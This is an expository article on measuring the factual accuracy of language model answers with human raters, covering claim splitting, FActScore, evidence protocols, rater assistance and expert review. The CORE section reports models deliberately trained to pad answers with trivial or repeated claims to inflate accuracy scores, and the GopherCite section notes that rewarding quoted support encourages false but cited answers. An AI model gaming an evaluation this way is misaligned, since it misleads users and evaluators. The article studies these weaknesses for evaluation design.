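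The same arithmetic applies to raters' mistakes. A rater with a false alarm rate of 1% who judges 20 claims per answer will wrongly report an error in about 18% of flawless answers. An organiser who wants to approve or reject whole answers should therefore have someone recheck each reported error. This adds little work, because most claims aren't reported as errors.

### True claims that mislead together

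An answer can be inaccurate even when each of its claims is supported, contrary to what every method so far assumes. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, show that this can happen when several people share a name. A model might write that Michael Collins was born in County Cork and piloted the command module of Apollo 11. The first claim is true of the Irish revolutionary and the second of the American astronaut, so a rater who checks each claim separately will find support for both and miss the error. Chiang and Lee found that four widely used open models tended to mix people up in this way. They propose D-FActScore, a version of FActScore for text with ambiguous names, and the models scored more than 10% lower on it than on the original. FActScore can overestimate accuracy by this much on such names, but most questions don't involve them.

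The order of true statements can mislead as well. Suppose an answer says that Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, and then that Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal. Both events happened in 1956, but this order makes the nationalisation look like retaliation, when it came first and helped cause the attack.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from such cases. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had GPT-4o-mini break each one into events. An algorithm shuffled the events, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a fluent new summary in the shuffled order. Two people checked a sample of 50 summaries with four shuffled versions each. They found that the meaning had changed in at least 96% of cases at every level of difficulty, while the events had stayed the same in at least 98%.

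The researchers measured how often a scoring method gives the original summary a higher score than a shuffled one, where 50% is chance. FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, reached 50.5%. The same model reached 64.2% when it gave the whole summary a single score, the approach that claim-by-claim methods are meant to improve on. Splitting the summary into claims therefore removed information that the model could partly use.

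As a repair, Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore, which separates events from descriptions and also checks the order of events:

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_O + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

Here α is the share of claims that describe events, *S*<sub>E</sub> and *S*<sub>D</sub> are the shares of correct events and correct descriptions, and *S*<sub>O</sub> is the share of event pairs in the right order. If a text has four correct events and swaps two neighbouring ones, five of the six pairs are in order, so *S*<sub>O</sub> is 0.83. DoveScore reached 65.3%, far above FActScore but only one point above a single score from the same model. On the most subtle shuffles, it did slightly worse than the single score (57.9% against 58.6%).

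These results come from a small model and measure faithfulness to a source text, so human raters or stronger models may do better. Until someone tests that, an organiser can keep the full answer on the screen while raters judge each claim, then ask them whether the claims together give a false impression. The splitting program in Niwa and colleagues' study can also help, because it states causes, times and comparisons that a sentence leaves implicit. This turns at least some false impressions into claims a rater can check.

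### Trivial and repeated claims

A model can also raise its precision by stating the obvious. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write biographies full of uninformative statements, such as that a footballer is part of a squad. They trained another version to repeat easy facts in different words. When a program checked the claims, Mistral-7B's FActScore was 54% before this training, 83% for the uninformative biographies and 78% for the repetitive ones. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82% after training on uninformative text.

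Jiang and colleagues' repair, Core, filters the claims before anyone checks them. It starts from statements that are true of nearly everyone in the subject area, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes". Another model estimates how likely each claim is, given such a statement, and the claim's weight is

$$w = -\log(\text{probability of the claim})$$

With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely in advance has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. Core keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight, provided no claim in the set follows from another. If an answer says "Collins was a pilot" and "Collins was the command module pilot of Apollo 11", normally only the more specific claim counts. The filter also removes claims that follow from the obvious statements.

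| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| Uninformative, by GPT-2 | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Core reverses the ranking, and did so with other splitting methods and subjects too. But the researchers had no human ratings to check the scores against. For example, adding Core to SAFE lowered the score for ordinary answers to medical questions from 83% to 71%, and nobody knows whether the lower figure is more accurate. Core also depends on the models that estimate probabilities and decide which claims follow from others.

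The filtered score no longer measures the share of true statements. GPT-2's uninformative biographies got 0.7% although most of their claims were true, because Core had removed almost all the true ones. The filtered score is useful for detecting padding, but an organiser should report it next to ordinary precision. Core's weights also measure how surprising a claim is, not how important it is. The claim that the *Ever Given* blocked the canal in March 2021 is hard to guess, but it doesn't help a user who asked about the nationalisation. A simpler version for human raters is to merge duplicates, delete trivial claims and weight the rest by importance before checking starts.

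### What the answer leaves out

Claim-by-claim rating covers only what an answer says. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that says she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. A reader can't follow her story from this biography, even if every claim in it is correct.

FActScore also ignores requests that a model declines. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies. Counting each refusal as zero would lower its score from 58% to 50%, but that would be harsh, because declining is better than making up a biography. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of refusals and the average number of claims alongside the score, so that readers can see whether a model scored well by declining requests or making few claims.

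F1@K doesn't solve the problem of omissions, since it counts claims regardless of their content. An answer about the Suez Canal could leave out the nationalisation and still reach *K* with facts about ships and locks. It is more reliable to list the required facts before rating starts and define recall as the share of them that the answer states correctly. The Suez question has two required facts, the years 1869 and 1956. Answer B gives both and A gives one, so F1 is 1.00 for B and 0.62 for A. Someone who knows the subject has to write a list for every question, so this works for a fixed set of test questions but not for thousands of live conversations.

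## Giving raters search tools and sources

After answer A is split into ten claims, someone still has to find a page that confirms Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956 and decide whether to believe it. Organisers can make searching optional, require raters to record the source and passage behind each verdict, or give all raters the same fixed set of sources.

### Who finds the evidence

Optional search is the easiest to set up, but the organiser can't tell how a rater reached a verdict. A rater who marks "1952" as correct may have found a bad page, misremembered the year or thought it plausible. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look facts up, but the crowdworkers still missed most errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had 475 crowdworkers judge sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The crowdworkers could research each sentence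 online, and individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of about five people per sentence raised this only to 80.6%, so raters often made the same mistakes.

If raters have to record a source and a passage, they can't submit a verdict without opening a page, and a second person can check the verdict by reading a few lines. The only extra work is copying the passage. However, a rater can still stop at the first page that agrees with the answer, or cite a page that is wrong.

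With a fixed set of sources, the organiser does the searching and every rater reads the same pages. Disagreements then come from how raters interpret the evidence rather than from what they found. The organiser can also exclude unreliable sites. FActScore did this with English Wikipedia. The main drawback is that some claims can only be settled by pages outside the set.

### A protocol with fixed sources and recorded passages

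Niwa and colleagues combined the second and third arrangements in JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark for automatic fact-checkers. People produced its labels, so the same procedure would work for accuracy ratings. The researchers started with 85 questions based on misleading information from Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. They collected two answers to each question from a pool of eleven language models, and a program split the 170 answers into claims. Removing duplicates and unreadable claims left 1,913.

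Before searching, the researchers drew up a list of 1,397 web domains that could count as evidence. It includes:

- domains that the Japanese registry issues only to verified organisations, such as government bodies, universities and companies
- the sites of 73 members of the Japanese newspaper association
- the sites of 1,029 companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
- 322 domains that Japanese Wikipedia pages about politics, incidents, disasters and elections cite at least twice

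They added the last two groups after raters in a pilot needed sources that the first two didn't cover. They excluded blogs, because it is often unclear who is responsible for the content, and two fact-checking sites, because a program could copy the verdict from them. Excluding fact-checking sites makes sense for a benchmark, but an organiser who only wants correct ratings has less reason to do it.

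A language model then wrote a search query for each claim. In one example from its instructions, the claim is that the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake had a magnitude of 7.6, and the query is for the earthquake's magnitude, without the number. Leaving out the number is good practice because a search that includes it is more likely to find pages that repeat it. The researchers kept up to ten pages on the approved domains from the top 30 results, with an average of 9.42 per claim.

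Three professional raters judged every claim independently. Each read the question and the full answer, then went through the pages in order and stopped once the evidence was sufficient. The rater labelled the claim as supported, refuted or undecidable, and also marked whether it was a main claim, a supplementary one or irrelevant to the question. For a supported or refuted claim, the rater normally recorded one page, the relevant passage and the time. If the claim was refuted, the rater also marked the smallest part that would have to change for it to be true. Raters couldn't follow links to other pages or use pages that required a login or payment.

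Evidence overrode a verdict of "undecidable", and verdicts that still conflicted went to a majority vote. Together, these two rules settled 98% of the factual labels. A majority vote settled 97% of the importance labels, and two more raters discussed the rest.

As a check, two other people relabelled 50 of the claims from the recorded passages, and both agreed with the final factual label in 94% of cases. This suggests that the passages support the labels. It can't show whether another page would have reversed a verdict, because the two people saw only the passages the first raters had chosen.

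Stopping at the first sufficient page carries a similar risk. If that page is wrong, all three raters may reach the same false verdict in perfect agreement. An organiser could show the pages to each rater in a different order, or require a second independent page for main claims. Neither remedy would add much work, but Niwa and colleagues didn't test them.

### What one answer costs

The raters spent 294 hours on the work, or about three minutes per verdict. Each claim gets three verdicts, so checking one takes about nine minutes and costs about $7.50. An average answer has 11.3 claims, so checking it takes about one hour and 40 minutes of raters' time and costs about $85.

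FActScore paid only 10 to 15 cents per claim, partly because most of its claims had one rater instead of three. But even a single verdict in JSFactCheckBench cost $2.50. The FActScore raters also had an easier task, because they looked up facts about a person in one encyclopedia.

Organisers can reduce the cost by checking only the main claims, which make up 483 of the 1,913 claims, or fewer than three per answer. Having three raters check these would cost about $21 an answer, plus the cost of sorting the claims first. That may be enough to find out whether a model answers questions correctly, but the raters would miss errors in the supporting details.

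### Which date a verdict applies to

Because facts can change, JSFactCheckBench gives every claim a reference time. Unless a claim mentions its own date, this is the date the researchers collected the evidence, and only evidence available by then counts.

This matters for a large share of ordinary questions. Niwa and colleagues report that the answers to 46% of their questions can change over time, and that about half of those could change within a year. One such question is whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app.

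A reference time also determines what the score measures. The eleven models include GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the published examples have a reference time of February 2026. If a law changed after a model's training ended, an outdated answer counts as an error. This is right for measuring whether users would get correct information, but less fair as a test of what the model learned. To separate the two, an organiser can label each refuted claim as "never true" or "no longer true".

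Both old and new evidence can make benchmark labels wrong. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) collected fresh evidence for several sets of labelled claims and had three language models use it to judge the claims. When all three models contradicted the existing label, the researchers compared the old evidence with the new. They concluded that the old evidence was outdated or incomplete for 57 of 500 claims in one benchmark, 73 of 733 in another and 245 of 5,000 in a third.

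The three counts may be too high, because Eldifrawi and colleagues reject a correct label in one of their own examples. The benchmark labels as true the claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" that masks don't stop the public from catching coronavirus. He did write in February 2020 that masks weren't effective for the general public. Eldifrawi and colleagues prefer "false" because a 2021 article explains that officials had wanted to save masks for health workers and later reversed their advice, but the reversal doesn't change what the Surgeon General had said. Raters need to know both the time a claim refers to and the date of the page they are reading.

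### The claims that stayed undecided

The 559 undecidable claims make up 29.2% of the total. The search found at least one approved page for all but two claims, so in nearly every case the raters had something to read, but it didn't settle the question.

Some of these claims, such as one about a secret agreement, may be impossible to check from public sources. The protocol probably prevented raters from checking others. It excluded PDF files to save time, although governments and companies publish many of their reports as PDFs. Raters also couldn't follow links or try a better search.

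Undecided claims are about as common among main claims (29%) as among supplementary ones (28%). When a main claim is "undecidable", the organiser doesn't know whether the answer to the user's question is right.

A second round of open search would be sensible for the 140 undecided main claims. At 15 minutes per claim, it would take one rater 35 hours and add about 12% to the total rating time. The rater should record new sources in the same way, and the organiser should report how many verdicts depend on pages outside the approved list. Otherwise a model whose claims get a second search can't be compared fairly with one whose claims don't.

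Claims that something did not happen need their own rule. One example in JSFactCheckBench is the claim that Japan's weather agency did *not* announce that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. Few pages report the absence of an announcement, so raters label such a claim as supported if none of the candidate pages mentions the event. They leave the source empty and add a comment. This is practical, but a bad search query can lead raters to label a false claim as supported. It would be safer to give these claims a separate label, or to count them as supported only after raters have searched the places where the event would have appeared.

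### When the model supplies the evidence

An organiser can also have the model cite its sources, so that the rater only has to compare an answer with a short text. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a test for this called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement passes if a rater would agree with the sentence "According to the source, [statement]."

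Rashkin and colleagues first showed raters the model's text without the source and asked whether they could understand all of it. If they could, they then saw the source and said whether it fully supported the text. The researchers hid the source at first because raters who could see it were too forgiving of vague text and used the source to fill in what was missing. Five raters judged each item, and the whole text failed if a single detail was unsupported.

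The report should include both the share of answers that raters understood and the share of those that the source supported. For one small model that hadn't been trained for the task, raters understood only 43% of 200 answers, and the source supported 82.6% of those. Only about 36% of the answers passed both steps, so reporting the second figure alone would make the model look better than it was.

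Judging whether a claim is true "according to the source" can require inference and background knowledge. If a source gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, a rater can work out his age at its release. To check that the *Lord of the Rings* films last 558 minutes in total, a rater has to add three running times, know which films belong to the trilogy and assume that the claim refers to the cinema versions. Raters with different background knowledge may reach different verdicts, so the instructions should specify what knowledge and assumptions raters can add to the source.

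The test measures whether a claim is faithful to its source, and Rashkin and colleagues explicitly avoid judging whether the source is right. If answer A said the canal was 250 kilometres long and cited a web page that gave that length, the claim would pass even though the figure is wrong.

GopherCite, a question-answering model from DeepMind, cites short quotes that a program copies exactly from web pages. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quote supported it. The evidence had to be enough "to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters found the best versions' answers both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation.

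DeepMind then used a similar method for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), raters saw a web excerpt next to each answer that used one. When Sparrow used an excerpt to answer a factual question, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the excerpt 78% of the time.

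Glaese and colleagues didn't treat this as a measure of correctness. Some of them separately checked Sparrow's answers in 100 conversations against outside sources, ignoring the model's own evidence. They rated around 80% true or mostly true. The two percentages come from different conversations, so their similarity doesn't show that the supported answers were the true ones.

Evidence can also make a chatbot seem more trustworthy. After the conversations, raters described Sparrow as trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of cases, compared with 54% for an earlier version without search. Since Sparrow also gave more correct answers, some of that extra trust was deserved. But trust ratings don't measure whether people can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, because the ratings would also rise if a display made people trust every answer more, including the false ones.

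### Why support by a page is not truth

Menick and colleagues found a large gap between support and truth when they tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from models. In one set of ratings, raters saw the answers with their quotes and found 59.3% plausible and supported. In another, raters saw the same answers without the quotes, along with examples of correct and incorrect answers from the dataset, and found only 22.4% truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers must therefore have been supported but untruthful.

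For example, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and supported this with a quote about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Comments from the raters suggest they knew these answers weren't literally true. The instructions mentioned truth but didn't explain how to treat slogans or fiction. TruthfulQA is designed to be difficult, so the gap should be smaller for everyday questions.

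Sources can mislead in less obvious ways too. A model may cite one study when several others have failed to repeat its result, or present one side of a dispute as settled. It may also find no quote to support a true answer, because few pages state that an energy drink does not give people wings. Menick and colleagues point out that rewarding supported answers then encourages a model to give a false answer that a quote supports.

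A list of approved sources prevents some of these errors, for example by excluding anonymous blogs, but even good sources contain mistakes, and no list covers every subject. Some approved sources also have an interest in the answer. JSFactCheckBench accepts companies' own websites, which are useful for checking a product's features but not for checking whether the product harmed anyone.

Original sources have the same weakness. According to Eldifrawi and colleagues, professional fact-checkers prefer official records and original statements to news reports about them. One of their examples is Donald Trump's 2025 claim that the Biden administration had spent millions on "making mice transgender". News outlets called the claim false, while records on the White House website seemed to support it. But Trump's administration ran that website in 2025, so the page was an original source for what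 the administration said but a less independent one for whether it had described the research fairly.

Raters who judge factual accuracy from a cited page should assess separately whether the page says what the answer states and whether the page is reliable on that point. GopherCite and Sparrow partly combined these questions by asking raters whether the evidence convinced them. Separate ratings would show whether the model misread its source or chose an unreliable one. For main claims, raters should also look for evidence beyond the sources the model chose.

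### Which kind of help leaves errors visible

Raters can work faster if a program finds passages for them or explains whether a claim is true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these kinds of help. The claims came from a game in which people wrote true and false statements about Wikipedia articles to fool other players. Each of 80 crowdworkers judged 20 claims under one of five conditions. One condition provided no evidence, another provided ten Wikipedia passages, and a third provided an explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages.

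| Help shown | Verdicts right, all claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People spent about one minute per claim with ChatGPT's explanations, compared with two and a half with the passages. Overall accuracy was nearly the same. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw no evidence. Many said that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the topic. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, which suggests that they didn't notice a difference.

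Overall accuracy depends on how often the explanations are right. If that share is *a* and people rely on explanations as they did in this study, explanations give better results than passages when

$$0.87a + 0.35(1-a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1-a)$$

This is true when *a* is above about 70%. ChatGPT's explanations were right for 78% of the claims, and current models would probably do better, so explanations seem better by this formula. However, the rater then contributes very little. People who read the explanations were right 74% of the time, so they would have done better by copying ChatGPT's verdicts. Organisers pay human raters largely to catch errors that a program misses, and explanations reduced raters' accuracy most in those cases.

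Si and colleagues tried two remedies. One group read two ChatGPT arguments about each claim, one for it and one against. Another group saw the explanation together with the passages. Both reduced people's reliance on wrong explanations, but neither made people's judgments more accurate than the passages alone did.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested help for raters on a more realistic task, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their fact-checking program searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached it. The program was right on 87.7% of sentences, better than the crowdworkers' majority verdict.

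Crowdworkers were still useful where the program's confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where it was 62% or less, the program was right 60.5% of the time and the crowdworkers 71.3%. Using the crowdworkers' verdicts for these sentences and the program's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

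They then tested ten forms of help. People relied on the program too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing only search results and selected quotes helped when the program was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If the same 280 sentences went to people, those people must have judged about 85% correctly.

These figures are not detection rates. Jain and colleagues counted "unsupported" and "disputed" sentences as inaccurate, and they counted a rater's "can't confidently assess" as a wrong verdict. An organiser who cares about missed errors should calculate the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately.

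As raters gained practice, search results and quotes stopped improving their accuracy, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict reduced it. A tool that helps new raters in a short trial can therefore become useless or harmful later. Organisers can detect this by continuing to give raters some known-answer items without help and comparing their accuracy with and without it every few weeks.

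Combining people and programs may bring smaller gains on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the combination improved on the AI system alone by only 0.4 percentage points. People were right and the system wrong on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect method of choosing between their verdicts could have added at most 8.9 points. Before paying for a combined process, an organiser should measure this share on a sample of their own answers.

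## Choosing between crowdworkers, trained raters and experts

Raters can use evidence only if they understand it. Anyone with an encyclopedia can correct a wrong year in an answer about the Suez Canal. The false claim that blood thinners dissolve clots is harder to catch because it sounds right. A rater has to suspect it, find a source that distinguishes drugs that stop clots from growing from drugs that dissolve them, and judge whether the mistake could harm anyone.

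Organisers can hire crowdworkers, trained raters or experts. Crowdworkers usually have no special preparation. Trained raters have practised the task but not studied the subject, while experts have studied the subject or work in it. Experts cost more and are harder to find, so an organiser needs to know which errors only they would catch.

### What experts notice

The claim about blood thinners comes from Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, through a freelancing site. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The experts compared pairs of answers, some written by people and some by GPT-3, to questions from Reddit. They chose the better answer in each pair and wrote a paragraph explaining why.

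The researchers then compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowdworkers who had rated answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI system that looked up web pages. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers relied more on whether an answer was short and specific, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject.

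Some of the experts' comments relied on knowledge that fact-checking the answers would not have turned up. One expert, comparing two explanations of why people go bald on top of the head, pointed out that both left out genetics. A crowdworker who checks each claim against a web page has no reason to look for a cause that neither answer mentions.

The numbers are weaker evidence than the examples. The experts' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room to mention accuracy, and the two groups judged different questions and different models. Xu and colleagues also counted only how often raters mentioned accuracy, which doesn't measure how often they were right about it.

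Expertise doesn't remove the need for a separate accuracy rating either. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding reason in both groups, and it was equally common in each. So experts who give an overall preference rating can still choose the more readable answer over the more accurate one.

Experts also disagree with each other. Two experts in the same field chose the same answer about 80% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues argue that experts value different qualities, so disagreement doesn't mean that one of them made a mistake. That is probably true in many cases, though some disagreements may have been about facts.

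The experts earned $3.25 per question and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each, which works out to $6.50 to $13 an hour. An organiser who needs doctors or lawyers should therefore expect to pay far more.

### Separate questions for clinicians and lay people

Medicine has some of the most detailed rating designs, because errors can hurt people and patients can't easily spot them. To evaluate Med-PaLM, Google's medical language model, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) divided the rating by what each group could judge. Clinicians rated each answer on 12 questions, including whether it matched scientific consensus, could cause harm, or had incorrect or missing content. Five lay people rated only how well the answer addressed the user's intent and how helpful it was.

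Before the main rating, three clinicians each judged 25 answers from each of the question sets, and the researchers revised the instructions until the clinicians' ratings converged. Nine clinicians then rated answers to 140 health questions without knowing who or what had written them. The answers came from other clinicians, from Med-PaLM, and from Flan-PaLM, the general model on which Google built it:

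| Clinicians' judgment | Clinicians' answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 92.9% | 61.9% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 5.7% | 29.7% | 5.9% |
| Misses important information | 11.1% | 47.2% | 15.1% |
| Contains inappropriate or incorrect content | 1.4% | 16.1% | 18.7% |

Med-PaLM's answers look as good as a clinician's on consensus and harm, but raters found inappropriate or incorrect content in them about 13 times as often. If Google had asked only about consensus, it would have missed this difference. The researchers suggest that Med-PaLM's longer answers left out less but had more room for errors. The question about inappropriate or incorrect content doesn't measure accuracy alone, though, because content can be inappropriate without being false.

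Only one clinician rated each answer, so the study couldn't measure agreement on the final ratings. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), which evaluated Med-PaLM 2, used 15 physicians from the US, the UK and India, with three raters per answer to the same 140 questions. Three of the 15 had written some of the physicians' answers for the earlier study, but they never rated their own, and eight to ten weeks passed between writing and rating.

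Agreement was above 0.8 on 10 of the 12 questions and above 0.6 on the other two, one of which was whether the answer missed important content. Physicians may find it easier to agree on what is wrong in an answer than on what it should have included.

### How well lay people spot bad medical advice

Google didn't ask its lay raters about accuracy in the Med-PaLM study, and other research suggests this was wise. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians judged whether GPT-3's answers to 150 patients' questions were accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. Then 96 members of the public each read ten answers, without being told the source, and said whether each was valid.

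Lay people called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of GPT-3's low-accuracy answers, and 81% of doctors' answers. If "not valid" counts as marking an error, their detection rate was 13% and their false alarm rate was 5%. They may have rated the doctors' answers less valid than GPT-3's low-accuracy ones because of a halo effect, since they also found the doctors' answers harder to understand.

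The 13% probably makes the public look worse at judging accuracy than they are, because the physicians' labels are also flawed. An answer could be labelled low-accuracy without containing a false statement, if three of four physicians said "maybe". The labels may also reflect the physicians' opinion of AI. Three of the four later rated the doctors' answers as well, knowing which answers came from a model, and gave the model's answers significantly lower scores for accuracy. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Shekar and colleagues read this as a bias against AI. The two groups were small and made up of different people, but hiding the source is easy, so organisers should do it for experts too.

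Lay people did better in a newer study, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), which had 115 people judge 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. One answer in each group of three was inaccurate. On average, 58% of participants disagreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate (the detection rate), 19% were neutral, and 23% accepted it. For the accurate advice, an average of 14% disagreed (the false alarm rate).

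| Inaccurate advice about | Rejected it | Neutral | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |

Participants did best on heartburn, which many people have had, and missed more errors about chest pain, where a delay can be fatal. Each complaint had only one inaccurate answer, so the wording of that answer may matter more than the subject.

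Denecke and Gabarron labelled the advice themselves, without a clinician, and used a program to generate deliberately wrong answers. Deliberate errors are often easier to spot than a model's ordinary ones, which may explain much of the gap between 58% and 13%. People who felt confident about understanding health information did not trust the advice significantly more or less than others, so such confidence is not a good basis for selecting raters.

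### Letting physicians write the criteria

Experts can cover more answers in the same time if they write down what a good answer must contain and someone else checks answers against the list. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, works this way. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with a similar design, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a point value, which is negative for things an answer should avoid, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. A checker records whether the answer meets each criterion.

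For a question about a baby's fever, a physician might award points for asking the baby's age and subtract them for recommending aspirin. A checker with no medical training can look for the word "aspirin" without knowing why it is dangerous for children.

The method can miss errors that the physician didn't foresee. If an answer recommends a drug that no criterion mentions, the checker has nothing to compare it with. HealthBench also has a general criterion against factually incorrect information, but the checker needs medical knowledge to apply it, which the physician's criteria were supposed to replace.

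Responses also earn points for completeness, good communication and following instructions, so the total score isn't an accuracy rating either. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, therefore reports accuracy separately from completeness. Its human coders had no clinical expertise. The researchers used a language model to check 41,180 physician-written criteria, about 30% of which described content to avoid.

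Physicians often disagree on whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Each combination of answer and criterion usually had two verdicts, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

That figure flatters them, because most verdicts were positive. Physicians said that 77% of criteria were met, so two who gave that share of positive verdicts at random would disagree in

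$$2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23 \approx 35\%$$

of cases. Real disagreement was a little under two thirds of that, which puts chance-corrected agreement at roughly 0.36. This is far below the figures for Med-PaLM 2, although the questions differed and the two studies may not have corrected for chance in the same way.

Replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences in overall strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained another 15.8%. The researchers attribute the remaining 81.8% to particular cases, but this can't all be disagreement, because some answers meet their criteria and others don't.

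Missing information was a clearer cause of disagreement. If a conversation left out context or used ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as for a conversation with no uncertainty. Disagreement was no more likely when medicine had no settled answer. An organiser can supply missing details such as the patient's age or the dose, but the gain would be modest, since missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

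Three language models classified HealthBench's criteria, and by majority vote about 70% expressed what an answer should do rather than a fact or a procedure. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with more of this wording. They might therefore agree more on a plain accuracy question than on HealthBench as a whole, but the data don't cleanly test this.

Having more than one physician rate each item helps. Suppose every criterion has a right answer and physicians make mistakes independently. If two of them disagree 22.5% of the time, each is wrong about 13% of the time, and a majority of three would be wrong about 5% of the time. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because physicians share some mistakes, for example when they learned the same outdated advice.

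### Narrow fields and short reviews

The organiser should match experts to claims where possible, instead of sending the whole answer to one person, because a medical degree doesn't make someone an expert on every medical claim. For example, an answer about a rash may include a claim about how a drug affects the heart, and a heart specialist may know little about skin diseases.

There is little evidence for matching experts closely to the subject they rate. In the HealthBench data, physicians who judged cases in their own speciality disagreed with colleagues about as often as physicians who judged cases outside it. But Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's speciality from the cases they had judged, and they warn that the test could easily have missed a real effect. Agreement is also a poor measure here, because a specialist who notices an error that the other raters miss will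 disagree with them.

Experts also need enough time. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions, mostly in academic subjects, for testing language models. Graduate-level reviewers commented on each question before an organiser and an expert reviewer approved it. FutureHouse, a research company, later used its own AI search tool and outside experts to examine the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation.

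The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. That is enough time to see whether a question is clear and difficult, but often not enough to find and read the research behind it. An expert's approval under these conditions is weak evidence that the answer is true.

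The organisers also asked the public for corrections after the release. In their own check of a health-focused subset, experts disputed 18% of the answers, or 25% under a stricter count closer to FutureHouse's. The exact share of bad answers is uncertain, because the two checks covered different questions and a paper that contradicts an answer can itself be wrong, but even 18% is high for a set of official answers.

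Ríos traces the problem to how the organisers selected questions. They kept only those where leading models' answers didn't match the official answer, and a question with a false official answer easily passes that test. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with false official answers. If models solve 80% of the other 950, the filter removes 760 good questions and leaves 190. Nearly all of the 50 bad ones stay, because a model would have to make the same mistake as whoever wrote the question to match the official answer. The share of bad questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

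If an organiser makes a test harder by keeping the known-answer items that most raters get wrong, many of those items will have wrong labels. Careful raters would then fail them.

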